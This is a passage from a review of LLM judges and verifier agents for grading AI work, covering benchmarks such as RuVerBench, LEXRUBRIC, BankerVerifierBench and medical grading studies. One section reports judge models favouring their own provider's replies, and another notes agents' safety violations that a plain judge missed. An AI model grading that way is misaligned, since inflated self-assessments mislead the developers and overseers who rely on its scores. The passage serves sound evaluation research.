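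The other 11 models were GLM-5.1, Seed 2.0 Pro, MiMo v2.5 Pro, two DeepSeek V4 models, two GPT-OSS models and four more Qwen models. Across all 18, the judges did worst on logic and facts in the reports, and on tool use and rules in the coding trajectories. A judge may have to inspect every tool call in a long record to check a rule about tool use, but it can usually check a format at a glance.

The best judge was therefore about as accurate as people on reports and one point less accurate on coding. The comparison slightly favours people because the final labels came from their own verdicts. If both human groups made the same mistake, their answer is scored as correct, and any judge that avoided the mistake is marked wrong.

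Model size mattered much more for long records. The small Qwen3.5-9B was 3.3 points behind GPT-5.4 on reports but 17.8 points behind on coding. A small model may therefore be good enough to judge a three-page memo but not the trajectory that produced it.

A judge with good balanced accuracy can still raise many false alarms. In the coding set, people found 698 criteria met and 145 unmet. A judge that judges 90% of each group correctly would rightly fail about 130 of the unmet criteria and wrongly fail about 70 of the met ones. Roughly a third of its "unmet" verdicts would be wrong, compared with about 2% of its "met" verdicts. A developer whose criteria are met and unmet in similar proportions should check a failure before changing the agent, and can correct the overall score once they know the judge's error rates on met and unmet criteria.

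### Typical errors

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. One is that the judge often passes an output that meets only part of the criterion. For example, one criterion required a table row about a particular study to contain the study's title, a statistical test and a point about industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B passed a row that gave the market, the period and the main conclusion.

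The opposite error is adding a requirement. Claude Opus 4.7 failed a report that described a GitHub filter for copied public code because the report did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. Judges can also apply a different rule instead of the criterion. When a criterion required an agent to write to the user in Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed English messages because the user had written in English.

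The same model can be strict on one type of work and lenient on another. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding, where it often treated steps as required when they were optional or their condition had not arisen. On research reports, it tended to accept partial reasoning and near-matches. Claude Opus 4.7 was more lenient on coding and stricter about facts and formatting in reports. The coding prompt allowed only "success" and "fail", so adding a "not applicable" verdict might prevent some of GPT-5.4's errors.

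Changing the judges' instructions had unpredictable effects. Peng and colleagues added a paragraph telling six judges to pass only explicit and complete fulfilment. On coding, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points and Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. But they tested this on only a fifth of the benchmark. That subset has about 170 coding criteria, of which perhaps 30 were unmet, so a few verdicts can move the score by several points. Any such wording is best tested with the intended judge on examples that people have labelled.

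### Several criteria in one call

When a language model judges each criterion separately, it has to read the whole output every time. For 20 criteria and an average coding trajectory, that adds up to about a million tokens, so many developers put several criteria into one call.

Judging several criteria in one call was fairly safe for research reports. With two to four criteria per call, the scores of six judges changed by between −6.5 and +2.3 points. It was much riskier for coding trajectories. With two criteria per call, Kimi K2.6 lost 20 points, although Seed 2.0 Pro lost only 1.9. With four or five, every judge lost accuracy, and GLM-5.1 lost as much as 35.4 points. Peng and colleagues suggest that having to find evidence for several questions in the same long record divides the judge's attention.

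### Voting and repeatability

Another common method is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. If a single call is right with probability *p*, the majority of an odd number *k* of independent calls is right with probability

$$P_k = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}$$

Taking the majority of three votes makes the judge's usual answer more likely to be the final result, whether or not that answer is correct. If the judge gets a criterion right 90% of the time, voting raises its accuracy to 97.2%, but if it gets the criterion right 30% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 21.6%.

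In Peng and colleagues' tests, most of the gain from majority voting came with three to five votes. Five votes improved DeepSeek V4 Flash by 4.3 points on coding, but no judge gained much more than a point on reports. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points on coding with three votes, but with nine it scored 3.6 points lower than with one. GPT-OSS-120B was wrong in most of its nine runs on 19.8% of the coding criteria. On those criteria, a single vote was right 10.5% of the time and a majority of five was right 4.4% of the time.

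GPT-OSS-120B's overall coding score was nevertheless very stable, with a standard deviation of 0.68 points between runs, but this doesn't show that the judge was reliable. Without human labels, a developer can measure whether a judge repeats its verdicts but not whether they are correct. Han and Kim found that Claude Haiku 4.5, with random variation switched off, never changed a HealthBench verdict across three runs, while GPT-6 Luna's verdicts differed in 8.6% of the comparisons between runs. These results don't show which judge agreed better with physicians.

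Repeatability is still useful, because if verdicts change at random, a developer can't tell whether a small rise in the agent's score means the agent improved. Criteria whose verdicts keep changing are also worth having a person read.

### Legal work

RuVerBench's items come from research and coding, so developers of professional agents need evidence from their own fields. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers 649 Chinese legal questions, some from real people seeking advice and some in the style of judicial examinations. Legal experts wrote 12,337 yes-or-no criteria for these questions, each testing one thing. A criterion normally contains the legal facts that the judge needs. For example, one requires the answer to cite Article 456 of the Civil Code and state that a lien takes priority over an earlier mortgage or pledge.

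The judge, Qwen3.6-27B, decided one criterion per call. To check it, three legal experts graded six models' answers to 50 of the questions. On average, the judge agreed with an expert on 79.36% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.589. The average question has 19 criteria, so the judge would disagree with a given expert on about four criteria per answer.

The judge's ranking of the six models was closer to the experts'. It put 90% of the pairs in the same order as an expert did, because errors on individual criteria partly cancel out over 50 questions. Such a judge is useful for choosing a model but much less suitable for deciding whether a particular memo can go to a client, because four doubtful verdicts may include one that the decision depends on.

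Chen and colleagues also report that three other judges each ordered at least 98.69% of pairs of models the same way as Qwen3.6-27B. Many of those pairs were easy to order, because four of the 18 models scored below 18% and the rest scored above 56%. The comparison also measures only how often the judges agree with one another.

A language model judged far less accurately in an experiment that asked it to mark broad qualities. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models on the written examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides public procurement disputes. Each model had to write a judgment on a set of facts. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked these judgments, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

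| Author of the judgment | Committee, out of 100 | GPT-4o, out of 100 | Committee on legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o on legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o passed three judgments that the committee failed. The committee found citations in them to provisions that do not exist, and to real ones that were irrelevant to the point at issue. GPT-4o still gave each judgment 28 of the 30 points for its use of the law. For language and style, it scored two of the judgments only one point higher than the committee did, and the third five points higher. The judgments looked professional, and at first they seemed sound even to the committee.

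GPT-4o is an old model and three texts are a small sample, so Karp and colleagues' figures can't be used to predict how a current judge would perform. The marking scheme was also part of the problem, because the criterion "Uses existing, necessary and applicable laws" combines at least three questions and leaves the judge to choose a number from 0 to 30. A list of the provisions the case requires would have given the judge something definite to look for.

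### Medical work

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies published up to February 2026. They compared the results of those that measured agreement between judges and human experts in a common way:

| Measure | Studies | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 13 | 0.66–0.96 | 0.83 |
| Cohen's kappa | 10 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.78 |
| Correlation between scores | 13 | 0.40–0.94 | 0.69 |

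The task seems to explain much of this variation. Judges that checked individual facts in accounts of hospital stays agreed with experts on 89% of 13,290 statements. Agreement was 73% for mental-health counselling, where the rubric covers more subjective qualities. In one study, Claude Opus 4.6 validated medical concepts with a kappa of 0.78, but only 0.24 after the researchers altered the concepts. A judge can apparently do well on sound material and still miss faults, and testing it on mostly good work would not reveal this.

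Measured agreement can depend just as much on which human judgments the model is compared with. In another study, the judge agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority of experts in only 51%. Before accepting a figure, developers should check what counts as "agreement with experts" and which model was the judge, since the most common one in the review was GPT-4o.

Li and colleagues describe several recurring biases in language model judges, which may reward fluent language despite factual errors or mistake good organization for completeness. Judges can also favour longer answers and, when comparing two answers, the first one. Judging a single answer on one criterion removes the order bias, but fluency and length can still influence the result. Some judges also reported faults that the work did not have.

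*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) shows which way such errors can lean. Afrasyab took 50 HealthBench conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A safe reply would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question. Four models replied to each conversation, and four judges decided whether each reply was appropriate. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians then labelled 50 of the 200 replies without knowing which model had written them.

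| Grader | Replies judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician. The two clinicians agreed at a kappa of only 0.47, so the size of the judges' error depends on whose standard is right. Measured against the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 gave 17 false passes and one false fail. This imbalance matters to a hospital considering whether to rely on the score if it worries more about overconfident advice than about unnecessary questions.

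The test had flaws. Of the 33 different shortened messages in the labelled sample, Afrasyab counted 14 that could still be answered and 7 that were administrative or rewriting tasks, where uncertainty was irrelevant. These flaws do not seem to explain the judges' leniency, because the gap between the judges and the human majority was wider on the 28 replies where clinical information really was missing (29 percentage points) than in the whole sample (21).

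### Judges and their own provider's models

GPT-5.5 was both a judge and one of the models under test in Afrasyab's study. It judged 86% of its own replies appropriate, while the other three judges averaged 70% for the same replies. Some of that 16-point gap reflects a generally more lenient standard, since GPT-5.5 also scored the other models' replies about 5 points higher than the other judges did. The remaining 11 points are an estimate of its bias towards its own replies.

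The same calculation gives 11 points for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Claude. A statistical model of all the votes showed an effect of this kind across the four providers (p = 0.04), but the estimate for GPT-5.5 alone was too uncertain to rule out no effect. The study included only one model from each provider, so it cannot show whether judges favour their provider's models in general or only replies in their own style. Afrasyab also cites work by Pombal and colleagues, who found self-preference even with objective criteria, large enough to shift HealthBench-style scores by several points.

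The effect can be large enough to change a ranking. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it judged its own replies overconfident in 14% of cases and ranked second of four. When only the other providers' models judged, the figure was 30% and GPT-5.5 ranked third. Developers can easily avoid this by choosing a judge from a different provider than the agent's model. For comparing agents from several providers, a panel with one judge from each is fairer. Dropping any one judge from Afrasyab's panel left the ranking unchanged.

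### When judges agree with one another

Panels are a popular way to make up for the faults of single judges, and disagreement within a panel seems to offer a way to find unclear criteria without extra work. Han and Kim tested whether resolving such disagreements brings the verdicts closer to those of people. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, all at low or minimal reasoning settings. In a total of 129,770 requests, the judges graded news summaries, chatbot conversations and HealthBench responses that people had already rated.

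The procedure first split each rubric into clauses, which the judges applied to a fifth of the material. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed examples and the judges' reasons but no human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random, in the same way. Without this control, a rise in agreement might only have shown that any rewriting helps. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and tests before the evaluation.

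For the news summaries, the rewriting increased agreement among the judges, as intended. Krippendorff's alpha rose to 0.646, which was 0.069 higher than with the original rubric and 0.074 higher than with the control. But agreement with the human experts did not detectably change. The correlation with their ratings differed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two sets, no effect on either kind of agreement met the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance.

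For example, item 8 for the audit memo requires a step that could show whether other payments left the bank without prior approval. Suppose the judges disagree about whether comparing all 412 payments with the log counts, and an editor rewrites the item to require a larger sample. The judges now agree, but they fail memos that the audit managers would accept. The disagreement showed where the item was unclear, but only the managers could say what it should mean. Han and Kim recommend using judges' disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then resolving them with a small set of human labels or the original instructions to the annotators.

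Clearer criteria may still be useful despite the experiment's results. The summary rubrics asked for scores from 1 to 5 on qualities such as coherence and relevance, for which people's standards are hard to put into words. On HealthBench, the rewritten clauses affected only 15% of the items. The editor might also have found better wording with human labels.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied the difference between consensus and correctness more directly. In one part of the study, five judges and three people rated 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two judges, between two people, and between a judge and a person:

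| Quality rated | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person | Judge and person, relative to two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with one another as well as people did, but their judgements differed from people's. Someone who looked only at the first column could easily have mistaken the judges' consensus for human-level judgement. The gap between the judges' agreement with one another and their agreement with people was much smaller for task quality, the only rubric with requirements that raters could verify.

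The geometry in the title comes from treating each grader's scores as an arrow. If two sets of scores have a correlation *r*, the angle between their arrows is

$$\theta = \arccos |r|$$

Mukherjee and colleagues measured the disagreement between two sets of scores as an angle, with 0° for perfectly correlated scores and 90° for unrelated ones. They set one person's scores aside, averaged the other two people's, and measured how far that person and each model judge were from the average. On linguistic acceptability, the judges were 11.0° further from the average than the person was. On task quality, they were 4.3° further, and the best judge was slightly closer than the person.

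This method avoids overstating how well the judges agree with people. The average of three people's ratings is more stable than one person's, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If Mukherjee and colleagues had compared the judges with that average, the correlation on task quality would have been 0.519 instead of 0.418. That would have made the judges seem to agree with people better than people agree with one another (0.474).

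Mukherjee and colleagues also found that combining judges moves the result towards the judges' shared standard, not the human one. Afrasyab's panel had a similar limit. All four judges found 31 of the 50 labelled replies appropriate, but the stricter clinician agreed on only 74% of those. Measured against that clinician's labels, requiring a unanimous vote reduced false passes to 8, compared with 16 when two votes were enough. The sample is too small to establish the best rule, but a unanimous vote is sensible where a false pass does more harm than a false fail.

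Panels of judges may work better on concrete criteria. In RuVerBench, the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding. A majority vote corrects an error that only one of three judges makes, but it can't correct one that all three share, such as a mistaken idea of good style.

### Where judges come close to people

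In these studies, LLM judges did worst mostly when they assessed broad qualities or gave marks on a scale. The evidence for using them is strong when the criterion is concrete. The best judge in RuVerBench was as accurate as trained annotators on research reports, and language models agreed with code on nearly all of Meyer and colleagues' very explicit checks.

Peng and colleagues removed ambiguous criteria before they tested any judge, so their results apply only to rubrics that have been repaired in a similar way. A single yes-or-no question per criterion is not always enough, as the 79% agreement on legal questions shows. That figure may be lower partly because Chen and colleagues compared their judge with individual lawyers, who have their own quirks, while Peng and colleagues used labels that people had checked and settled. Legal substance may also be harder to judge than the content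 of a research report.

A judge cannot decide even a concrete criterion if it has no access to the evidence. To decide item 5 of the audit memo, for example, it would have to open the outage notice that the memo cites.

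## Judges that open the files and recompute the figures

A text-only judge lacks the evidence in unopened documents such as the outage notice. It may also miss faults in a spreadsheet formula, a page's layout or a record that the agent changed, because a plain-text version of the work may not show them.

### What gets lost before the judge sees it

A spreadsheet cell displays a number, not the formula that produced it. *MBABench* (2026), a benchmark of financial spreadsheets, includes a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows in which Claude pasted in correct numbers that it had calculated elsewhere, so those columns would not update if someone changed an input. A text copy of only the values would look the same as one from a sound workbook. People miss this fault too. In *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), bankers chose the better of two AI-made deliverables, and many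 admitted afterwards that they had not checked whether the key values had formulas behind them.

The grader in *MKA* uses both page images and code, because text extraction omits charts and formatting, while page images hide formulas and can cut off wide sheets. Even a judge that reads the workbook directly can make mistakes. If a script wrote the formulas, the file may hold no calculated values until a spreadsheet program recalculates it, and a judge that skips this step would find blanks in a good model.

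*MBABench-2.0* (2026) offers a partial solution. Its judge reads the workbook as text, along with a list of stored format settings from which it can infer whether the totals stand out. But to judge whether the spreadsheet model still works with extreme inputs, it has to reason from the formulas. A judge with a spreadsheet program could change the inputs in a copy and check the results.

The judge can also receive an incomplete record of the agent's actions. In *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined software that copied an agent's messages into the judge's input but left out its tool calls. Of the 60 steps to be judged, 53 appeared blank, although the software's own checks had passed. Claude Opus 5 declined to judge any of the 26 blank steps that were errors. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 20 of them, but it also flagged 22 of the 27 blank steps that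 were correct. Comparing a few of the judge's inputs with the original records by hand is worthwhile.

The best evidence about changed records is often in the service that holds them. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent's trajectory, the services' own logs and a snapshot taken after the run. A plain LLM judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the full grading system detected. That system includes code that checks the tool calls and logs for forbidden actions, so the comparison does not show that a more capable LLM judge would have caught the missed violations.

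### Four designs

Dücker and colleagues compared four open-source verifiers that differ in how they access the evidence. Item 5 of the audit memo requires the memo to cite any document that explains an exception, and each verifier would check that requirement differently.

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) introduces AutoRubric, a general framework for grading text with rubrics. The framework sends each criterion to the model in a separate call, and the model answers "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess" and gives a reason. In the comparison, AutoRubric received the agent's trajectory (messages, tool calls and their results) but no files, so the outage notice was in its input only if the agent had opened the notice during the run.

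In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) built Archipelago to grade tasks from banking, consulting and law. The software compares the files before and after the agent's run and extracts text from the documents that changed. One model picks out the output that a criterion concerns, and another decides whether the output meets it. For item 5, the judge would receive the memo but not the outage notice, because the agent never changed the notice. Vidgen and colleagues found that their judge was right on 98.5% of 747 verdicts. However, only 58 of their 480 tasks require a file, and the others end in a message, which is much easier to grade.

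Agent-as-a-Judge follows a fixed workflow. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, designed it for small software projects. It maps the project's files, locates those that a requirement concerns, reads them, retrieves relevant passages from the trajectory and asks a model for the verdict. Zhuge and colleagues added these steps one at a time and measured agreement with a human consensus on 365 requirements:

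| Steps in use | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Asking the model only | 65.0% |
| Plus a map of the files | 76.0% |
| Plus reading the files | 82.2% |
| Plus locating the relevant files | 90.4% |
| Plus retrieving from the trajectory | 90.2% |

They also tried giving the judge a memory of its earlier verdicts, but dropped it because one mistake led to others. This workflow could find the outage notice if the locating step picked the right file. It would follow much the same steps for a criterion about fonts.

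Gandalf is an agent that chooses its own steps and has a terminal and a file editor. It receives the task, the criteria without their weights, and the graded agent's last message. For item 5, it could search the file for payment 8, open the notice and compare it with the memo's reference. For a merger model, it could write a script that divides the combined company's net income by its shares and compares the result with the earnings per share in the workbook. It returns each verdict with its reasoning and the evidence it checked.

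### Three design principles

Dücker and colleagues built Gandalf on three principles. The first is that the judge should choose how to check each criterion. Two criteria that both require recomputing a figure may need different files and tools, so a developer cannot set the steps in advance.

The judge should work in the same environment as the agent, with the same programs, files and data services, but with read-only access. A judge with full access could damage the evidence just by recalculating a workbook and saving it. The Gandalf judge therefore starts only after the agent has finished, and runs under a separate user account on its copy of the files. Its tools cannot alter the environment's data either. The judge in *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use agents, starts in a new process for every case, so nothing it saw in one case can influence the next.

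The third principle is to supply the conventions of the field separately from the criteria. A criterion may require an adjustment to have the correct sign without specifying which sign accountants expect. The developer writes these conventions once for all the tasks and adds them to the judge's instructions.

### BankerVerifierBench

To compare the verifiers, Dücker and colleagues created BankerVerifierBench, the set of 2,464 criteria whose human agreement figures appeared earlier. They drew 24 of BankerToolBench's 100 tasks at random and took one agent run for each, half by Gemini 2.5 Pro and half by GLM-5. Two practising investment bankers independently judged every criterion using the original files. A senior reviewer settled their disagreements and corrected verdicts where necessary.

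A language model sorted the criteria into nine kinds by what a verifier has to do to decide them. The table shows how common each kind is and how often each verifier was wrong, in percent, when all four used Gemini 3 Flash:

| Kind of check | Share of criteria | AutoRubric | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | Gandalf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute a figure from its inputs | 21.2 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 19.3 | 7.0 |
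| Inspect fonts, colours and layout | 16.5 | 17.0 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 16.1 |
| Match a value with the brief or source data | 16.2 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 4.8 |
| Confirm that required sections, files and columns exist | 13.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 13.6 | 4.9 |
| Trace a value across sheets or files | 9.2 | 14.1 | 14.5 | 28.8 | 15.4 |
| Check labels and headings | 9.1 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 16.0 | 9.0 |
| Check disclosures and the strategic argument | 5.2 | 9.3 | 8.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 |
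| Check dates and the order of periods | 5.0 | 11.1 | 14.1 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
| Check accounting logic and conventions | 4.6 | 16.2 | 13.0 | 23.9 | 10.9 |
| *All criteria* | *100* | *11.1* | *10.3* | *18.5* | *9.2* |

AutoRubric did surprisingly well without opening any files. Its error rate was only 1.9 percentage points higher than Gandalf's. When an agent builds a workbook with a script, the script contains the values and formulas, so the trajectory includes much of the deliverable. AutoRubric did worse where the answer depends on the finished file, as with layout and accounting logic.

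Even though Gandalf opened the files, it misjudged about one in six layout criteria. On criteria that required tracing values between files, it did slightly worse than the two verifiers that never opened them. A typical rubric here has about 100 criteria, so even the best verifier in the table gets about nine wrong per task.

### Accuracy and cost

The main accuracy measure is F1 on unmet criteria. A pass means grading all 24 tasks once. Its cost covers only the model calls, not Archipelago's document extraction.

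| Verifier and model | F1 on unmet | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| Archipelago, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.702 | $53.25 |
| AutoRubric, Gemini 3 Flash | below 0.864 | $80.92 |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.883 | $14.00 |
| Archipelago, GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.742 | $20.78 |
| Gandalf, GPT-5.4 | 0.892 | $49.46 |
| Archipelago, GPT-5.4 | 0.765 | $144.64 |

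The difference in F1 between Gandalf and Archipelago is large with the GPT models, but with Gemini it is small enough to be due to chance. Switching Archipelago from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-5.4 added about 238 false fails per pass and removed only 27 false passes. A plausible reason is that when the extracted text didn't show the evidence for a criterion, GPT-5.4 failed it, while Gemini tended to pass it.

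Reading the full trajectory for every criterion is expensive. With GPT-5.4, AutoRubric needed about 357,000 tokens of input per request, and one task cost $189, so Dücker and colleagues stopped that test. Gandalf was cheaper mainly because one session decides about half of a rubric and can reuse what it has already opened. They also varied the number of criteria per session:

| Criteria per session | F1 on unmet | Cost per pass |
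|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.858 | $9.87 |
| About 51 (two sessions per task) | 0.862 | $10.16 |
| 32 | 0.873 | $15.52 |
| 16 | 0.880 | $25.72 |
| 8 | 0.874 | $43.10 |
| 4 | 0.870 | $71.85 |

Gandalf costs more than Archipelago when it checks only four criteria per session, so its price advantage comes from grouping more criteria together rather than from the design itself. Grouping did little harm here, unlike in Peng and colleagues' tests on coding trajectories, perhaps because a verifier agent can go back to the files for each criterion. Sixteen criteria per session seems a sensible starting point for important work.

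The choice of model affects which mistakes the verifier makes. With Gemini 3 Flash, Gandalf passed about 115 of the 831 unmet criteria and failed about 111 of the 1,633 met ones. With GPT-6.1 Sol, it passed only about 22 unmet criteria but failed about 266 met ones. The F1 with GPT-6.1 Sol was 0.849, close to the Gemini figure, but an audit firm worried about false passes would much prefer GPT-6.1 Sol, even if it meant more rechecking.

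An earlier test by Lau and colleagues covered 1,356 criteria from 13 banking tasks. Gandalf wrongly passed 18.6% of the unmet criteria overall, but 39.6% of those about following the client's instructions.

### Do the principles explain the result?

Dücker and colleagues switched the banking guidance and the data services on and off, with 16 criteria per session:

| Data services | Guidance | F1 on unmet |
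|---|---|---|
| On | On | 0.877 |
| On | Off | 0.881 |
| Off | On | 0.873 |
| Off | Off | 0.877 |

Neither made a detectable difference to F1. With guidance, the judge marked criteria unmet 2.2 percentage points more often, so it found more real failures but also raised more false alarms.

The data services did not help because the graded agents had already saved the market data and company filings they retrieved, so the judge could read those copies, and because many criteria state the expected figure. For example, if item 5 of the audit memo said "the memo shall cite the outage notice as the explanation for payment 8", a judge could decide it from the memo alone. The judge needs the source documents when the developer has not worked out the answer in advance, as is normal when an agent handles real client work.

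The terminal and the files were available throughout the experiment, so it does not test whether opening files helps. It also does not test whether an agent that chooses its own steps beats a fixed workflow. The step-by-step results from Zhuge and colleagues are more direct evidence that reading the right files improves verdicts, but they come from small coding projects, not financial models.

A second dataset gives some support for working in the agent's environment. It has 396 criteria from 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as sending messages and arranging bookings. With Gemini 3 Flash, the verifiers scored as follows:

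| Verifier | F1 on unmet | Errors | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | 0.955 | 5.3% | $7.68 |
| AutoRubric | 0.934 | 7.6% | $1.43 |
| Archipelago | 0.842 | 21.8% | $1.53 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 0.827 | 19.8% | $12.12 |

Archipelago marked about half of the met criteria as unmet, probably because a sent message or a new calendar entry leaves little trace in a folder of documents. AutoRubric could read the tool calls and performed nearly as well as Gandalf at a fifth of the cost. Reading the trajectory may therefore be good enough for an agent that mostly acts through tools. Gandalf had no domain guidance on these tasks, so the third principle did not contribute to its lead.

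### Guidance for law and medicine

The value of guidance may be greater in fields where criteria leave more unsaid. Dücker and colleagues suggest citation rules for legal work, and checks of doses and contraindications against clinical guidelines for medicine. Their own guidance for banking contains conventions and instructions on how to inspect the files, but no answers to particular tasks. An invented version for a law firm and a clinic might include these entries:

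| | Convention | How to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A decision supports a proposition only if the majority of the court adopted it | Open each cited decision in the saved database and read the paragraphs around the cited one |
| Law | A later decision of a higher court prevails | Search the database for later decisions on the same point, up to its date |
| Medicine | A dose is per day unless the note says otherwise | Recompute doses that depend on weight from the latest weight in the record |
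| Medicine | The saved edition of the clinical guideline decides what counts as a contraindication | Compare each new drug with the patient's allergies, other drugs and latest kidney result |

A practising lawyer or clinician should write these entries, since a wrong convention would affect every task. The entries should explain how to apply the existing criteria without adding new ones. If the guidance made the judge fail any memo that lacks paragraph numbers, an agent that was not given this rule would lose points unfairly. The banking guidance increased false fails, so it makes sense to test new guidance by running the judge with and without it on work that experts have already labelled.

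### Who has tested this

Dücker and colleagues work at Handshake AI, the company that made both Gandalf and BankerToolBench, so the company that built the best-performing verifier also designed the comparison. They have released the code and the banking dataset, so anyone can rerun that part, but the personal-assistant dataset is internal. Each dataset covers only 24 tasks. The banking set has one run per task, from agents that are now old, and a stronger agent's faults may be harder to find.

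No independent team seems to have compared the four designs. Dücker and colleagues also compared their own verifier, Gandalf, with RewardKit, a similar verifier that the separate Harbor project developed at about the same time. RewardKit also sends an agent into the task environment to inspect the original files. Gandalf was detectably better with only one of four GPT models, by 0.012 in F1, and RewardKit cost 24–44% less. Their similar accuracy suggests that the general approach matters more than Gandalf's particular features.

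Google DeepMind's results with the *MKA* grader are independent evidence that a judge of this type can work well. The grader runs GPT-6 Luna in a fresh container with no web access, where it can view pages and run code. It judges all of a task's rubric criteria, 71 on average, in one session. Three experts judged the same criteria for 50 tasks without knowing which model had done the work. The grader agreed with an expert 96.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most experts failed, and failed 2.1% of those that most experts passed. Some false passes occurred because the grader credited an alternative figure when the agent had committed to a different one. Some false fails occurred because it read the code of an interactive page without running it.

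These criteria were unusually clear-cut, since all three experts agreed on 99.7% of them. Each one also states the expected value, so the grader did not receive the task's input files. Working out the right answer from a client's documents is harder, so a firm that wants its judge to do this should expect lower accuracy until it has measured the judge's performance on that task.

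## Panels of human experts

Every accuracy figure for an LLM judge or verifier agent depends on labels that people supply. Experts must also decide the items that no other grader can, such as item 8 of the audit memo for Marlow Tools, which requires a step that could reveal other payments released before approval. Experts often disagree about such items, so a panel needs a procedure for finding and handling disagreements.

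### How a panel reaches a verdict

Panellists need experience of the work they will grade, and there should be some evidence that they can grade it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, recruited people with at least four years in their occupation and an average of 14. Candidates also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. The quiz is worth copying, because a long career doesn't show that someone can apply a written criterion.

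Each panellist then needs the same criterion, evidence and written guidance on borderline cases. For item 8, the guidance could explain that a larger sample or a comparison of all 412 payments with the approval log counts, but a promise to "remain vigilant" does not. It should also cover mixed cases, such as a memo that proposes a suitable step and then calls it optional.

A pilot shows whether people understand the guidance in the same way. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated language models' replies to messages about mental health problems. They first spent 90 minutes going through the rating scales, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences. The practice examples were not part of the main set, which is sensible because the panel had already discussed them. If a pilot leads to new wording,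 a second round on fresh examples will show whether the wording helped.

The panellists should then grade independently. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) used a careful version of this procedure to establish diagnoses for 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg. The two specialists on each panel first reviewed the case separately, then met to agree on a diagnosis, the plausible alternatives and the reasoning. After agreeing, they assessed the ward's own diagnosis and then scored one from a language model. This order keeps someone else's answer from influencing the panel's.

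Graders shouldn't know who or what produced the work, although this is hard to guarantee. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

When two graders disagree, the reviewer should find out why before choosing a verdict. If one audit manager overlooked a paragraph, the reviewer can correct that verdict. If the managers read the guidance differently, the guidance needs new wording, and they should regrade every memo the change affects. If they read the guidance the same way but disagree about what good practice requires, a casting vote produces a label but leaves their disagreement unresolved.

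Experts can also agree on a wrong answer. Bassett and colleagues gave their most senior specialists both diagnoses for 20 cases in which their panels and the language models disagreed most. The results suggested that the models' combined diagnoses were better than the panels'. Because the cases were chosen for extreme disagreement, they don't show how often the panels erred overall. But they suggest that a reviewer should read some unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones, starting with those that a strong model contradicts.

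The developer should keep every original verdict and the reason for it, alongside the final label. Agreement statistics have to use the verdicts from before the discussion, because the process guarantees agreement afterwards. The original verdicts also show which labels came from a split panel. If an LLM judge differs from such a label, its verdict may simply match the minority's.

### Choosing the agreement statistic

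Cohen's kappa suits only one kind of panel. Caban matches each design to a statistic, roughly as follows:

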